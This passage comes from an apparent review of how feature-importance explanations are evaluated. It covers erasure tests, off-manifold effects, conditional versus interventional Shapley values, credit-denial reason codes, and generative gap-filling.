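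### A wrong ranking that appears to work

Hooker and colleagues' artificial data set, in which removing twelve uninformative features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, shows how a wrong ranking can earn credit. Each example is a list of 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and its label is positive when $z > 0$. Here $\eta$ is noise that all the features share and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. The lists $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, which are the informative features. In each of those, the shared noise is typically about ten times as large as the trace of $z$.

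Take feature 1, which is informative, and feature 9, which is not. A least-squares model (a linear model fitted by minimising squared error) can combine them:

$$d_9x_1 - d_1x_9 = \frac{a_1d_9}{10}\,z + \text{a little noise}.$$

The shared noise has cancelled. If the tester now replaces $x_9$ with its average of zero, the model is left with $d_9x_1$. This contains the term $d_1d_9\eta$, and the noise swamps the signal again.

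The worst possible ranking therefore appears informative. Hooker and colleagues also tested the correct order and a random one, and they do not say that the worst ranking scored better than the correct one. But the undeserved credit went specifically to the features the model used to cancel noise, and such uneven credit can change how explanations rank.

### Four explanations that tie

Jain and colleagues found a case where the test could not tell a real explanation from a random one. They used LIME, which removes random sets of patches from an image (1,000 times here), fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches were present, and takes each patch's weight as its importance. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. They graded four explanations for each network:

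- the network's own LIME explanation
- the LIME explanation of a network of the same design, trained from a different random start
- the LIME explanation of a network of the other design
- a random ranking

On ResNet-50, with blacked-out patches, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the vision transformer, with dropped tokens, their effects differed in the order one would hope for. The transformer's own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by its twin's. ResNet-50's explanation and the random ranking changed few.

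Jain and colleagues conclude that the bias from black patches outweighed the importance of the patches being removed. But ResNet-50's explanations may really have been little better than chance, since LIME had also computed them from blacked-out images. Their data give this some support. When they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, the top patches for one colour matched those for another hardly more often than random selections would. So the confound may have distorted the explanations, the grading or both. When they retrained ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images, the explanations' scores did separate, but retraining changes both the explanations and the grading. The two networks also differ in both design and method of removal, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

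Like LIME, an explanation method that learns a separate mask for each image, again using black, did no better than random on ResNet-50. Similar results occur with text. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, found that explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words.

### When the replacement value picks the winner

If the off-manifold effect depends on the values that replace the removed pixels, the ranking of explanation methods may depend on them too. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and up to 11 replacement values, including zero, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed a great deal with the replacement value, and was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

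To find the source, they turned to linear models, $f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i w_ix_i + b$, for which one can work out the best possible ranking. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$. A pixel removed early stays missing for the rest of the deletion curve, so the area under the curve is smallest when the largest falls come first. The best ranking is therefore the order of $w_ix_i$, and for a linear model four well-known methods all produce it:

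- Gradient-Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the change in the pixel.
- Occlusion measures the fall $w_ix_i$ directly.
- RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method of averaging over random masks, gives a pixel the score $b + \tfrac12\big(\sum_j w_jx_j + w_ix_i\big)$, which differs between pixels only in the last term.

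Suppose the tester instead adds random noise, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, to each "removed" pixel. The output then changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever value the pixel had, so the best order depends only on the weights. Saliency returns those weights, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Picard and colleagues conclude that these two methods are optimal for this replacement, but the sign in that result needs correcting. Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so removing the smallest weights first gives the lowest curve, which is the reverse of Saliency's order. With noise between −1 and 0, the result would hold as stated. In both cases the best order doesn't depend on the pixel values, which is enough to separate the two groups of methods.

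An invented example with three pixels shows how much the order can change. The last four columns give the average fall in the output when the tester replaces each pixel.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Set to 0 | Set to 0.5 | Add noise from 0 to 1 | Add noise from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Q | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
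| Best order | | | R, Q, P | Q, R, P | Q, R, P | P, R, Q |

Pixel P comes last under three of the replacements and first under the fourth. A linear model follows the same rule everywhere, so strange behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can't explain the change. If the pixels vary independently and 0 is a common value, an image with one pixel set to 0 isn't unusual either. The order changes because asking what would happen if a pixel were black is different from asking what would happen if it were a little brighter, and the two questions have different correct answers.

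This limits what can be concluded from the ResNet-50 result. A ranking that changes with the replacement value shows that the test is unreliable for comparing methods in general, but it doesn't show that the network behaved erratically on the altered images. In a deep network both causes probably contribute, and the rankings alone aren't enough to separate them.

Insertion rankings were much steadier on the same ResNet-50, even though the linear results imply that insertion should depend on the replacement just as much. Picard and colleagues explain this by their finding that about 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data. On their account, the methods that score well are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, and these tend to be the same methods whatever the starting image. If so, steady rankings are not evidence of accuracy,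 because the pixels that most quickly make an image look normal need not be the ones the network relied on for its original prediction. The explanation fits the curves, but it is an interpretation, not the result of a separate experiment. Insertion rankings varied more on the vision transformer.

### Correcting the score

One way to correct a deletion score is to discount the outputs on unfamiliar images. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, trained a separate network to rate how familiar an altered image is, from 1 for the original to 0 for a completely grey one. They multiplied each point on the deletion curve by this rating. They also used the rating to build RISE+, a variant of RISE that gives less weight to unfamiliar images.

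On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes, the correction changed which method scored better. For a ResNet-50, RISE had the better ordinary deletion score, with 0.187 against 0.212 for RISE+ (lower is better). After the correction, RISE+ was better, with 0.083 against 0.120 for RISE. The ranking also reversed for VGG-16. On ImageNet, RISE+ was narrowly better on both scores.

The reversal shows that the choice of score matters, but it is poor evidence that RISE+ is the better method, since both the method and the test use the same familiarity rating. The correction could also favor explanations made of scattered pixels, because a small area counts as good and multiplying by the rating shrinks the area whenever a deletion makes the image look strange.

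Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, took a different approach that needs no rating of familiarity. They assembled 40 test set-ups from five replacements, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. In each set-up they ranked several standard methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, in two ways. Removing the most relevant segments first gives the usual deletion curve, where a small area is good. Removing the least relevant segments first should leave the prediction intact for as long as possible, so there a large area is good. (With the same replacement, this second curve is an insertion curve read backwards.)

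The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant segments were removed first and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since only 100 photographs were used, but others were large. In a comparison of three methods, with gaps filled from random training images, Integrated Gradients ranked best when the most relevant segments were removed first and worst when the least relevant were. When a diffusion model filled the gaps with plausible image content, it ranked worst in the first case and best in the second. Blücher and colleagues point out that a researcher could in principle promote any method by picking a set-up in which it ranks best.

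Much of the disagreement followed a pattern that depends on $r$, the average height of the curve when the tester removes segments in random order. A harsh replacement makes $r$ small. If $r$ is 0.1, even a perfect explanation can beat the random ranking by only 0.1 when the most relevant segments go first, because the curve has so little room to fall, but it can win by up to 0.9 when the least relevant go first. A gentle replacement has the opposite effect. Each test therefore has conditions in which all the methods score about the same and small disturbances determine their order. The average gap between methods had a correlation with $r$ of 0.88 when the most relevant segments went first and −0.92 when the least relevant did.

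At the lowest values of $r$, the random ranking beat established methods in both tests. For simple replacements such as the average colour, $r$ was also lower with many small segments than with a few large ones, which agrees with the evidence on scattered pixels.

Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting one area from the other:

$$\text{symmetric relevance gain} = \text{area}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most relevant first}}.$$

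A random ranking scores zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order. The highest possible score is 1, whatever the value of $r$. Across the 40 set-ups, this measure gave only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between methods next to each other in the ranking and among the weaker methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided measures.

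Subtracting one curve from the other cancels any off-manifold effect that lowers both equally. The effect can be larger for a scattered ranking than for a compact one, as long as it is equally large at both ends of the same ranking. The subtraction can't cancel an effect that affects only one curve. For example, a black mask shaped like sunglasses keeps the prediction high when the most relevant region is masked first.

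Researchers now use this difference routinely. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports insertion minus deletion as "Faithfulness". In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce heatmaps that directly optimise the area under the curves. However, their scoring follows the older convention of using zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Because the replacements differ, the off-manifold effects in the two curves are no longer the same, and subtracting one curve from the other cancels less of them. Training on such a score also reinforces any ordering that improves it, whether by removing evidence or by pushing the image off-manifold. Møller and colleagues report that their heatmaps also do well on other measures, including a check that explanations change when the network's parameters are randomised.

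The combined measure does not always give a stable order. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet-50, and found the rankings as unstable as those from deletion or insertion alone. They attribute the difference between their results and those of Blücher and colleagues to the latter's choice of replacements, which they think removed too little information to expose the problem. They propose a replacement tailored to each network. The number of methods may also have contributed, because 12 methods can be ordered in far more ways than half a dozen and are more likely to include pairs with nearly equal scores.

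Shapley values show most clearly how much a replacement can favour a method, because computing them also requires filling gaps. Blücher and colleagues tested them by filling gaps from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values computed with the same filling scored 0.47 on the combined measure, those computed with the average colour scored 0.40, and LRP, the best of the other methods, scored 0.35. Matching the replacement to the test therefore raised the score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 difference between the mismatched Shapley values and LRP. Shapley values scored highest with either filling, but a lead of a few hundredths between two other methods could come entirely from the choice of replacement.

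## If the model really gives that output, in what sense is the score wrong?

Calling the off-manifold effect a distortion assumes that there is a true score to distort, and a defender of erasure tests can deny this. When the tester covered part of the image, the network's output fell from 0.90 to 0.45. Anyone who repeats the test will see the same fall, so the number correctly describes what the network does.

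Hase and colleagues raise this objection, although they go on to argue against testing with unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues had argued that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether lost information or unfamiliarity caused a drop in accuracy. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model "there is no ambiguity" about the cause. The tester replaced the features, and the replacement changed the prediction. The altered input could have been familiar only if the training data had been different, so asking what the output would have been in that case means asking about a different model.

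Splitting the fall in the model's output into lost information and an off-manifold effect doesn't answer the objection, because the split depends on the model's average output over realistic inputs. Someone defending the score can ask why it should match that average. Hase and colleagues therefore place the fault in how people interpret the score. They call explanations socially misaligned when people expect one kind of information from them and get another.

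### True but misleading

The term comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which examines text classifiers made of two networks. The first selects some of the words, and the second classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation by construction, because the second network received no other input. But the first network could determine the label itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The second network could then classify by the words' position, regardless of their meaning. The classification would still depend only on the selected words, but a reader who took those words as the reasons for it would be wrong.

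Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals by training another network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews with two possible labels, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another, where chance would give 50%. This shows only that nothing in the design ruled out the second network using the signal. As they point out, it doesn't prove that the network did so.

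Hase and colleagues apply the idea to importance scores, suggesting that people expect a score to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. The score should therefore depend on the training data, but not on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, or on the model's prior, meaning the assumptions its designer built in. The training data limit the influence of the seed and the prior on familiar inputs, but the model has no data to learn from for unfamiliar ones.

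Their single-word sentiment classifier is an extreme case. Every altered input is a lone mask token that never appeared in training, so the random seed can determine whether positive or negative words look more important. Each score is accurate for its own classifier. But it would be wrong to conclude that one classifier had learned to rely more on negative words, because the difference came from the seed.

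The same reasoning applies to the scores used to grade explanations. If comprehensiveness depends partly on the random seed, it does not measure only how well an explanation identifies what the model learned.

### How far the answer goes

Hase and colleagues base their account of what people expect on the standard description of these explanations, not on a survey, and they accept that expectations vary. They also acknowledge that the seed affects a network's outputs on familiar inputs, so its effect on unfamiliar inputs differs only in degree. The size of that difference is unclear because, although they trained ten networks with different seeds on each data set, their confidence intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between examples. They leave the question of how the seed and prior influence explanations to future work.

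Much of the confound has little to do with the seed. ResNet-50 classified patchy photographs as crossword puzzles because it had learned what crossword puzzles look like. Hooker and colleagues' linear model, which used uninformative features to cancel noise, did not depend on a seed, because least squares has a single solution for those data. In both cases the score fell because of something the model had learned.

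The idea of misalignment still applies to these cases, but for a different reason. The black patches lower the probability of "flatworm" because they are evidence of a crossword puzzle, but a reader concludes that the covered patches were evidence of a flatworm. The reader would make this mistake even if every seed gave the same result.

Misalignment also depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer whose cameras get splashed with mud may want to know how a classifier responds to dark patches, and the fall in the model's output measures that correctly. So the score is wrong only as an answer to some questions. Researchers who study Shapley values have debated in more detail which question an importance score should answer.

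### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. When researchers use them to explain a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the earnings. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

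where $N$ is the set of all features. The term in brackets is the gain when feature $i$ joins a group $S$, and the weights average this gain over every order in which the features could join. The value function $v(S)$ is the output credited to the group $S$ on its own. A model needs all its features to produce an output, so the researcher has to decide what $v(S)$ means.

Two definitions dominate. Write $X_{\bar S}$ for the features outside $S$. The interventional value function fills them with values drawn from the data without regard to the features in $S$:

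$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional value function uses only values that occur together with $x_S$:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

According to Sarpong and Commey, the interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take another value, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature.

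An erasure test with a fixed replacement value, such as black, resembles the interventional version but uses one replacement instead of averaging over many. The conditional value function is the same expectation that separates lost information from the off-manifold effect. The off-manifold effect is therefore an error if the conditional version is the right standard, but if the interventional version is right, an importance score should measure at least some of that effect.

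### The case for conditioning

Frye and colleagues use artificial outliers, in which five features contradict the rest, to argue for conditioning. The standard, interventional computation often failed to pick out those five features. Conditional values made far fewer errors at every level of noise. When the computation left out the five features and filled them in conditionally, the detector's outputs matched those for normal data.

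This experiment is good evidence on the question of why the detector flagged a particular point. Someone who asks that wants to know about the five contradictory features, not about outliers that the computation itself created. However, Frye and colleagues took the correct answer from the way they generated the data. A defender of the interventional version could reply that the detector really does flag the mixed points and that the scores accurately reflect this. The experiment is also a favourable case for conditioning, since the detector's whole task is to detect broken correlations.

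Frye and colleagues found a different problem when they averaged Shapley values over a whole data set to measure how much each feature contributed to a model's accuracy. They trained a decision tree on artificial data to predict death from two features, which they suggest thinking of as disease severity and treatment intensity. Severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment, so both features go with a higher death rate, but among equally ill patients more intensive treatment slightly lowers it. Interventional averaging gave treatment a negative value, as if the feature made the model less accurate. It put too much weight on rare combinations, such as a mildly ill patient who gets intensive treatment and dies. Conditional averaging gave both features positive values. Interventional averaging also gave a large negative value to a feature in a network that estimated the age of abalone,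 a shellfish, from closely correlated weights and lengths.

Some interventional inputs are impossible, not merely rare. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Filling in the third feature independently of the others almost always breaks that rule and produces inputs the model has learned little about.

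### The case against conditioning

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditioning is the mistake. Their simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Interventional Shapley values give the whole 1/2 to the first input. Conditional values give 1/4 to each input, including the one the model ignores, because observing either input reveals the other.

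Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a property of a person and the number that someone enters into a program. A person's income and postcode may share hidden causes, but each input is a separate cause of the program's output, and an operator can change one without changing the others. They conclude that an explanation of the program should use the interventional version and needs no theory of how the properties are related in the world.

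Their experiments add less than their argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional values came closer to this than conditional ones did, on both artificial data and smartphone sensor measurements. But for a linear model, that product is the interventional Shapley value, so only approximation error could have kept the interventional values from coming closer. Frye and colleagues' outlier test has a similar weakness in the other direction, because it also measures success by a standard that one side accepts and the other disputes.

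In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object to conditioning because it can violate an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model never uses. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional values for the other seven were not zero. An auditor seeing such scores might accuse a firm of using a characteristic that its model does not use.

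Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Exact measurements rarely repeat, so if a tester looks for patients with the same body mass index as the one being explained, the only match may be that patient. Then whichever feature the computation reveals first gets all the credit, and averaging over every order gives all the features the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the data would cause this. It helps to count similar patients as matches, which is called smoothing, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

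A learned approximation doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Frye and colleagues proposed training a second network to predict the conditional expectation from partial inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) that a network flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly would reproduce the same uninformative averages, though strong constraints on the network may prevent this. They also argue that someone can manipulate both conditional and interventional values by changing how the model behaves on very rare inputs.

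Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and point to another difficulty with conditioning. Suppose features A and B are independent and each adds 1 to the output. If feature C, an exact copy of B, is added, the conditional values become 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C, even if the model's output is unchanged for every real input. If B is a sensitive attribute, copying its column has halved its score. The scores for B and C still sum to 1 in this case, but when A and B interact, adding C can change A's score too.

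### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general. The interventional version is true to the model because it credits only what the model uses, while the conditional version is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information. The paper demonstrates the difference with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from health records of 25,535 people. The model doesn't use body mass index, but its inputs include waist circumference, which is correlated with it. The interventional version gives body mass index no credit, and the conditional version gives it some. By the Dummy axiom that credit is an error, but it could also alert an auditor that a model relies indirectly on an attribute its designers left out.

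Chen and colleagues then compare the two versions on two practical tasks. In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether borrowers will default. For each borrower, they ranked the features by each version, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. They interpret this as evidence that interventional values are more useful to rejected applicants.

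The experiment is an erasure test with the average as the replacement value. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds of default by that feature's interventional value, so the result follows almost directly from the algebra. Any erasure test with a fixed replacement measures the effect of changing inputs one at a time, so it tends to favour explanations that describe that effect. A conditional explanation may score low only because it describes something else.

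In the second task, the model matters only as a means of learning about biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to put weight on only one gene in a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A researcher deciding which genes to test next would rather know about every plausible candidate than only the one with weight in the model. Interventional values did about as well when Chen and colleagues instead fitted a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

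Chen and colleagues nevertheless think that being true to the model is best for most uses, because people usually want an explanation of the model. Some evidence suggests that people also find this kind of explanation easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions of Shapley values and gave the highest clarity rating to one that draws each missing feature independently of all the others. This version ignores even the correlations among the missing features, which makes the off-manifold problem worse. A clear explanation can still mislead, so the rating doesn't settle which version analysts should use.

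Researchers remain divided over whether to use conditional or interventional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default.

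### The two-feature example under both definitions

The four models with two identical features give the same outputs on the only inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but differ elsewhere. The table gives the Shapley values for the input (1, 1), assuming that the two real inputs are equally common.

| Model | Erasure score of $x_2$ (set to 0) | Interventional values of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional values of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
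|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(4x_1 + 4x_2 - 4)$ | 0.482 | 0.241, 0.241 | 0.241, 0.241 |
| $\sigma(8x_1 - 4)$ | 0 | 0.482, 0 | 0.241, 0.241 |
| $\sigma(8x_2 - 4)$ | 0.964 | 0, 0.482 | 0.241, 0.241 |
| $\sigma(12x_1 - 4x_2 - 4)$ | −0.018 | 0.491, −0.009 | 0.241, 0.241 |

The interventional value of $x_2$ is half its erasure score in every row, because half the values drawn at random from the data are 1, which $x_2$ already is, so replacing it changes nothing. The conditional values are the same for all four models because they depend only on outputs for real inputs.

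If a clerk might mistype $x_2$ as 0, the operator can use the erasure score to predict how each model will respond, whereas the conditional values don't show how the models differ. The conditional values are suitable for measuring how much $x_2$ reveals about the prediction, and they should be the same for all the models because either feature alone determines the output in every one.

The random starting weights can determine which of these models training produces, so by Hase and colleagues' argument the differences between the erasure scores are misaligned. That argument holds for a reader who wants to know what the model learned from the data, but not for one who wants to know about the model in use. $\sigma(8x_1 - 4)$ does ignore $x_2$, even if it does so by chance.

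*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two definitions, which averages the interventional outputs only over inputs on the data manifold. In the two-feature example, once $x_1$ is 1, the only such input is (1, 1), so the results equal the conditional values. The compromise would therefore also credit $x_2$ in a model that ignores it. When features are identical, a method can tell them apart only by testing inputs that never occur.

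### Letting the use decide

Shanklin and colleagues think such disputes persist because faithfulness is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that they would be enough to produce it. An evaluator has to decide which claim to test, which altered inputs to test it on and how to combine the results. In their view, the evaluator must justify these choices by the explanation's purpose.

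They distinguish such choices from errors in measuring something already agreed on, and say that the choice of replacement value can be either. Whether the off-manifold effect is a confound therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to know how a network responds to black squares, the resulting fall is correct. If the tester wants to know how much information the covered region held, and uses black as a convenient approximation, the off-manifold effect is a measurement error.

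Their main example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the notice to state the principal reasons. When the lender uses a scoring system, the official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". On a plain reading, this settles part of the dispute over Shapley values, because a lender could not name a factor its model ignores just because conditioning assigned that factor importance.

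Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, which serves as the replacement value. Shapley values divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated the method with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile closer to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people who only just passed.

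The purpose of the notice doesn't fully settle how to score the factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

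Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix that case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so neither would get any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes support a reference near the threshold but leave open how to treat factors that act together.

Some comparisons in this procedure may also be off-manifold, because each one mixes the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile, and the result may not resemble any real applicant. But when an applicant gets a mistake corrected and applies again, the lender runs the model on the old application with one entry changed. However unusual that combination is, the model's output for it helps decide whether the applicant gets the loan, so it is the right output to measure. The output for a photograph with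 a fifth of its squares blacked out usually isn't used to decide anything, so a tester who wants to know what the covered squares contributed to the original prediction has reason to look for a replacement that leaves the photograph looking ordinary.

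## Can a better replacement keep the altered input realistic?

To measure how much information a covered region held, a tester needs a replacement that removes that information and leaves an input the model can process as it processes its training data. Picard and colleagues set out these two demands, which conflict. For example, replacing a whole photograph with static removes all its information, but the result doesn't resemble a photograph.

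### An empty image for each network

Picard and colleagues measured how much information a replacement removes by tracking the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, which should shrink as evidence disappears. They measured the altered image's familiarity by its distance to the nearest training image. Among the usual replacements, those that removed the most information produced the images farthest from the training images.

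Since grey or black looks empty only to people, Picard and colleagues compute a separate empty image for each network by feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until it produces a chosen response inside a network. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase (where its peaks fall). Picard and colleagues fix the strengths $r$ at the average for the data set, which keeps the result somewhat photographic, and search for the phases $\varphi$ that solve

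$$\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. At the minimum, the last layer receives only zeros, which provide no evidence for any class. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. This replacement offered a better trade-off between the two measures than existing replacements.

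Part of that success follows from how the replacement is constructed. When the last layer receives zeros, its logits are just its bias terms, so an image made entirely of the replacement does well on removal almost by definition. But most points on a deletion curve come from images that mix photograph and replacement, and the optimisation does nothing to make these mixtures look ordinary. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image.

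### Five ways to remove a word

For text, Hase and colleagues compared five methods on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and ten on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Then they removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in one of these ways:

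- setting the model's attention mask so that it ignores those positions
- substituting the mask token
- deleting the tokens and closing the gap
- replacing the vector that represents each token with zeros
- marginalizing, which means filling the gaps with words that a language model considers likely and averaging the classifier's outputs

The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI, and by up to 2.42 and 4.72 on SST-2. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it was the only one that produced sentences made of ordinary words. For models trained in the usual way, Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token.

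They treat accuracy as a proxy for how closely the altered input resembles the model's training data. The same tokens are missing under every method, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to this resemblance. The result for marginalizing casts doubt on this. With a perfect language model and a perfect classifier, marginalizing would give the true probability of each label given the remaining words, and no method can predict more accurately than that. Since marginalizing came last, at least one of the two models must have been far from perfect. When 80% of a sentence is missing, BERT fills in most of the words, and these can change the sentiment. The classifier may then give the wrong label even though the sentence is realistic.

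Accuracy also can't show whether a method has removed the information, because a method that restored the missing words would score best. It measures how well the classifier uses the evidence it receives. By this measure, the mask token was one of the two best replacements, even though Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left it out of their experiments in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They expected it to be off-manifold because a classifier never sees it during its own training. BERT and RoBERTa do see mask tokens in their earlier, general training on text, which may explain the result.

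### Filling gaps with generated pixels

A generative model can fill a gap in a photograph with content that fits the surroundings. In principle, this removes the off-manifold effect. If the generator drew fills with the right probabilities given the surroundings, and the tester averaged the classifier's output over enough of them, the average would be the conditional expectation, and any fall in the output would be due only to lost information.

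Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, build explanations this way. Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to preserve the prediction:

1. Give each location in the image a 50% chance of being hidden.
2. Draw a random mask from those chances and hide the pixels it covers.
3. Have a generator, trained to complete photographs, fill the hidden area from the visible pixels.
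4. Run the classifier on the completed image and record the log-odds of the original class.
5. Adjust the chances so that the log-odds stay high while fewer original pixels remain visible, and repeat from step 2.

The search takes about a minute per image, and the final chances form the heatmap. To grade the heatmaps, Chang and colleagues removed pixels from 1,533 images in order of importance and filled the gaps with the same generator. FIDO needed to remove fewer pixels than its competitors to lower the classifier's score by a given amount. Chang and colleagues concede that the test may favour a method built with that generator, but they note that FIDO also did better with two other fills that depend on the surroundings than with blur, noise or the average colour.

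*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example of the problem that generated fills are meant to prevent. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, but to 0.003 when grey covered parts of the background and left the car visible. An occlusion test would therefore rate the background as far more important than the car. With generated fills, the drops were mostly smaller, and a large one occurred only when the car disappeared completely.

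Agarwal and Nguyen also tested how well different fills remove an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and used a classifier to identify the species. The classifier had been correct on 92.3% of the intact photographs.

| Fill | Species still recognised |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

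Blur is a poor way to remove a bird. Even blurring the whole photograph left an average confidence of 0.32 across 2,000 images. The comparison between noise and generated background is harder to interpret. Habitat is also evidence of species, so a classifier given only a convincing marsh should sometimes predict the species correctly. Noise leaves a bird-shaped patch of noise in the scene, and it may give the lowest figure because it disrupts the classifier as well as hiding the bird.

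Chang and colleagues used the classifier to judge fills by the opposite criterion. They hid random pixels in 1,000 images and counted a fill as good if the probability of the correct class stayed high, because they assumed that random removal should not destroy the evidence for that class. A generator that rebuilt the hidden part of the object would also score well on this measure.

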